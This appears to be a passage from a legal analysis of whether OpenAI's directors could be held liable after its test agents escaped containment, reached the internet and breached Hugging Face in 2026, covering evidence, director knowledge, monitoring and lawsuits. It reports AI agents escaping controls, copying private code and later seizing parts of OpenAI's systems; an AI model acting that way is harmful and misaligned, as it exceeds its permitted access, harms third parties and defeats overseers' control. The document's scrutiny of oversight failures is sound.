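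Axios reported that on-call staff "determined" on 27 June that the evaluation could continue, but OpenAI wrote that they "advised" this. If it was advice, someone received it and may have made the final decision. A claimant should ask who that person was and how they replied.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test or approve restarting it, which suggests that responsibility was unclear in July. But federal, Delaware and California evidence rules generally prevent a claimant from using later safety improvements to prove fault, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. OpenAI's new rules might still be admissible for another purpose, such as showing who controlled the tests if OpenAI disputed that.

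#### What the directors knew

The public evidence does not support this link. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using an improvised message board, but the leaders who dealt with the crash eight days later did not, so the directors may well not have known either.

OpenAI's behaviour after Hugging Face's announcement also suggests that it did not know its own models were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. That would be strange if senior people at OpenAI already suspected its models.

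The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. California can win its consumer protection and nuisance case without proving which, but a claimant suing the directors would have to prove that they knowingly ignored the signs.

The lost warning supports an argument that OpenAI had a poor reporting system, but not that it had none. An oversight claim would be stronger if the SSC's minutes showed that its members never discussed how OpenAI contained dangerous models during testing. Containment is arguably as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell.

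The more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI disclosed to California could also support a claim. If many happened before July and staff regularly reported them to the SSC, its members would have had reason to ask whether the tests were safe. No dated list of the incidents is public.

#### Why testing resumed

OpenAI's partial explanation is that it had put fixes in place. It removed the access that agents had misused and rebuilt the server. Its technical report lists three attempts by agents to reach outside websites on 6 July, all of which failed. But by early 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

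These facts are consistent with an honest mistake. They do not show whether staff tested the fixes properly, whether anyone wanted to wait, or what the consequences of a delay would have been. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. This is a serious gap for a claim about the mission, because someone could have approved the same restart either because they believed the danger had passed or because they were worried about a launch date.

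There is no public evidence that anyone considered investors' interests. A claimant might do better to ask why OpenAI had not extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. OpenAI has since begun putting significantly more computing power into such monitoring. If directors had earlier rejected a similar expansion to protect profits, that would be much closer to a breach of the mission-only rule than anything known about the restart. If researchers had just not yet extended the monitoring, the omission would be careless at most.

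OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff responded to the early warnings, so better evidence may already exist. The company may try to withhold some of that evidence. It has described CrowdStrike, the security firm it hired, as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers, which could support a claim of privilege. Such claims can fail. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the threat of litigation.

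#### What harm followed

Harm would be much easier to prove. The models copied private code and obtained limited internal data from Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that its response came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", which would help a shareholder show that the company itself suffered a loss.

Proving that an earlier decision would have prevented the harm is harder, but OpenAI has made some useful admissions. In its August post, it conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report published the same day has the weaker "could have". A claimant would quote the post, and OpenAI would point out that both sentences refer to hindsight.

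OpenAI also wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the intrusion was preventable. It may not have been preventable with the tools OpenAI had at the time, because the company improved its monitors after the incident using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour.

A court could still order useful remedies even though OpenAI has shut down the research model. California is seeking court-ordered changes at the company, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. An attorney general who proved a breach of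 the mission could ask for changes to how the SSC learns about failed tests.

### Would a later decision be easier to challenge?

The directors' knowledge would be much easier to prove for decisions made after July. The SSC had been overseeing the investigation for weeks when OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, so its members could not plausibly say that nobody had warned them.

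The incident also has a limited connection to Astra. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model gained control of parts of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as Astra but had different later training. A claimant could ask whether the SSC discussed this behaviour before allowing Astra's release, and what evidence persuaded its members that Astra was different.

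But OpenAI also had better safeguards by then, and its directors could argue that they had learned from what happened in July. The claimant would still need evidence that the directors ignored a warning or put investors first.

### The record that would change the answer most

The most important missing record is the first report to the SSC about the agents' behaviour, with its date and the members' response. If it arrived before 7 July and described agents escaping their controls, the members knew about the danger in time to intervene. If they asked for a delay, that would largely clear them. If they did nothing, the claimant would have the beginnings of a bad-faith case, which would become strong if they had replied about investors or a launch date.

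If the SSC first heard about the problem after 19 July, a claim that its members knowingly allowed the tests to continue would probably fail. The claimant could then argue only that they failed to ensure that such warnings reached them. The restart approval would be the next most useful document, but unless it involved a director, it would mostly show what staff had done wrong.

A shareholder of the Group could not normally get the SSC's copy, but California's attorney general can request it in the lawsuit. Delaware's attorney general could also demand it, and Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that her department has already served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that fifteen state attorneys general told the company in August to preserve everything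 about the breach, so the record should still exist if OpenAI had one.
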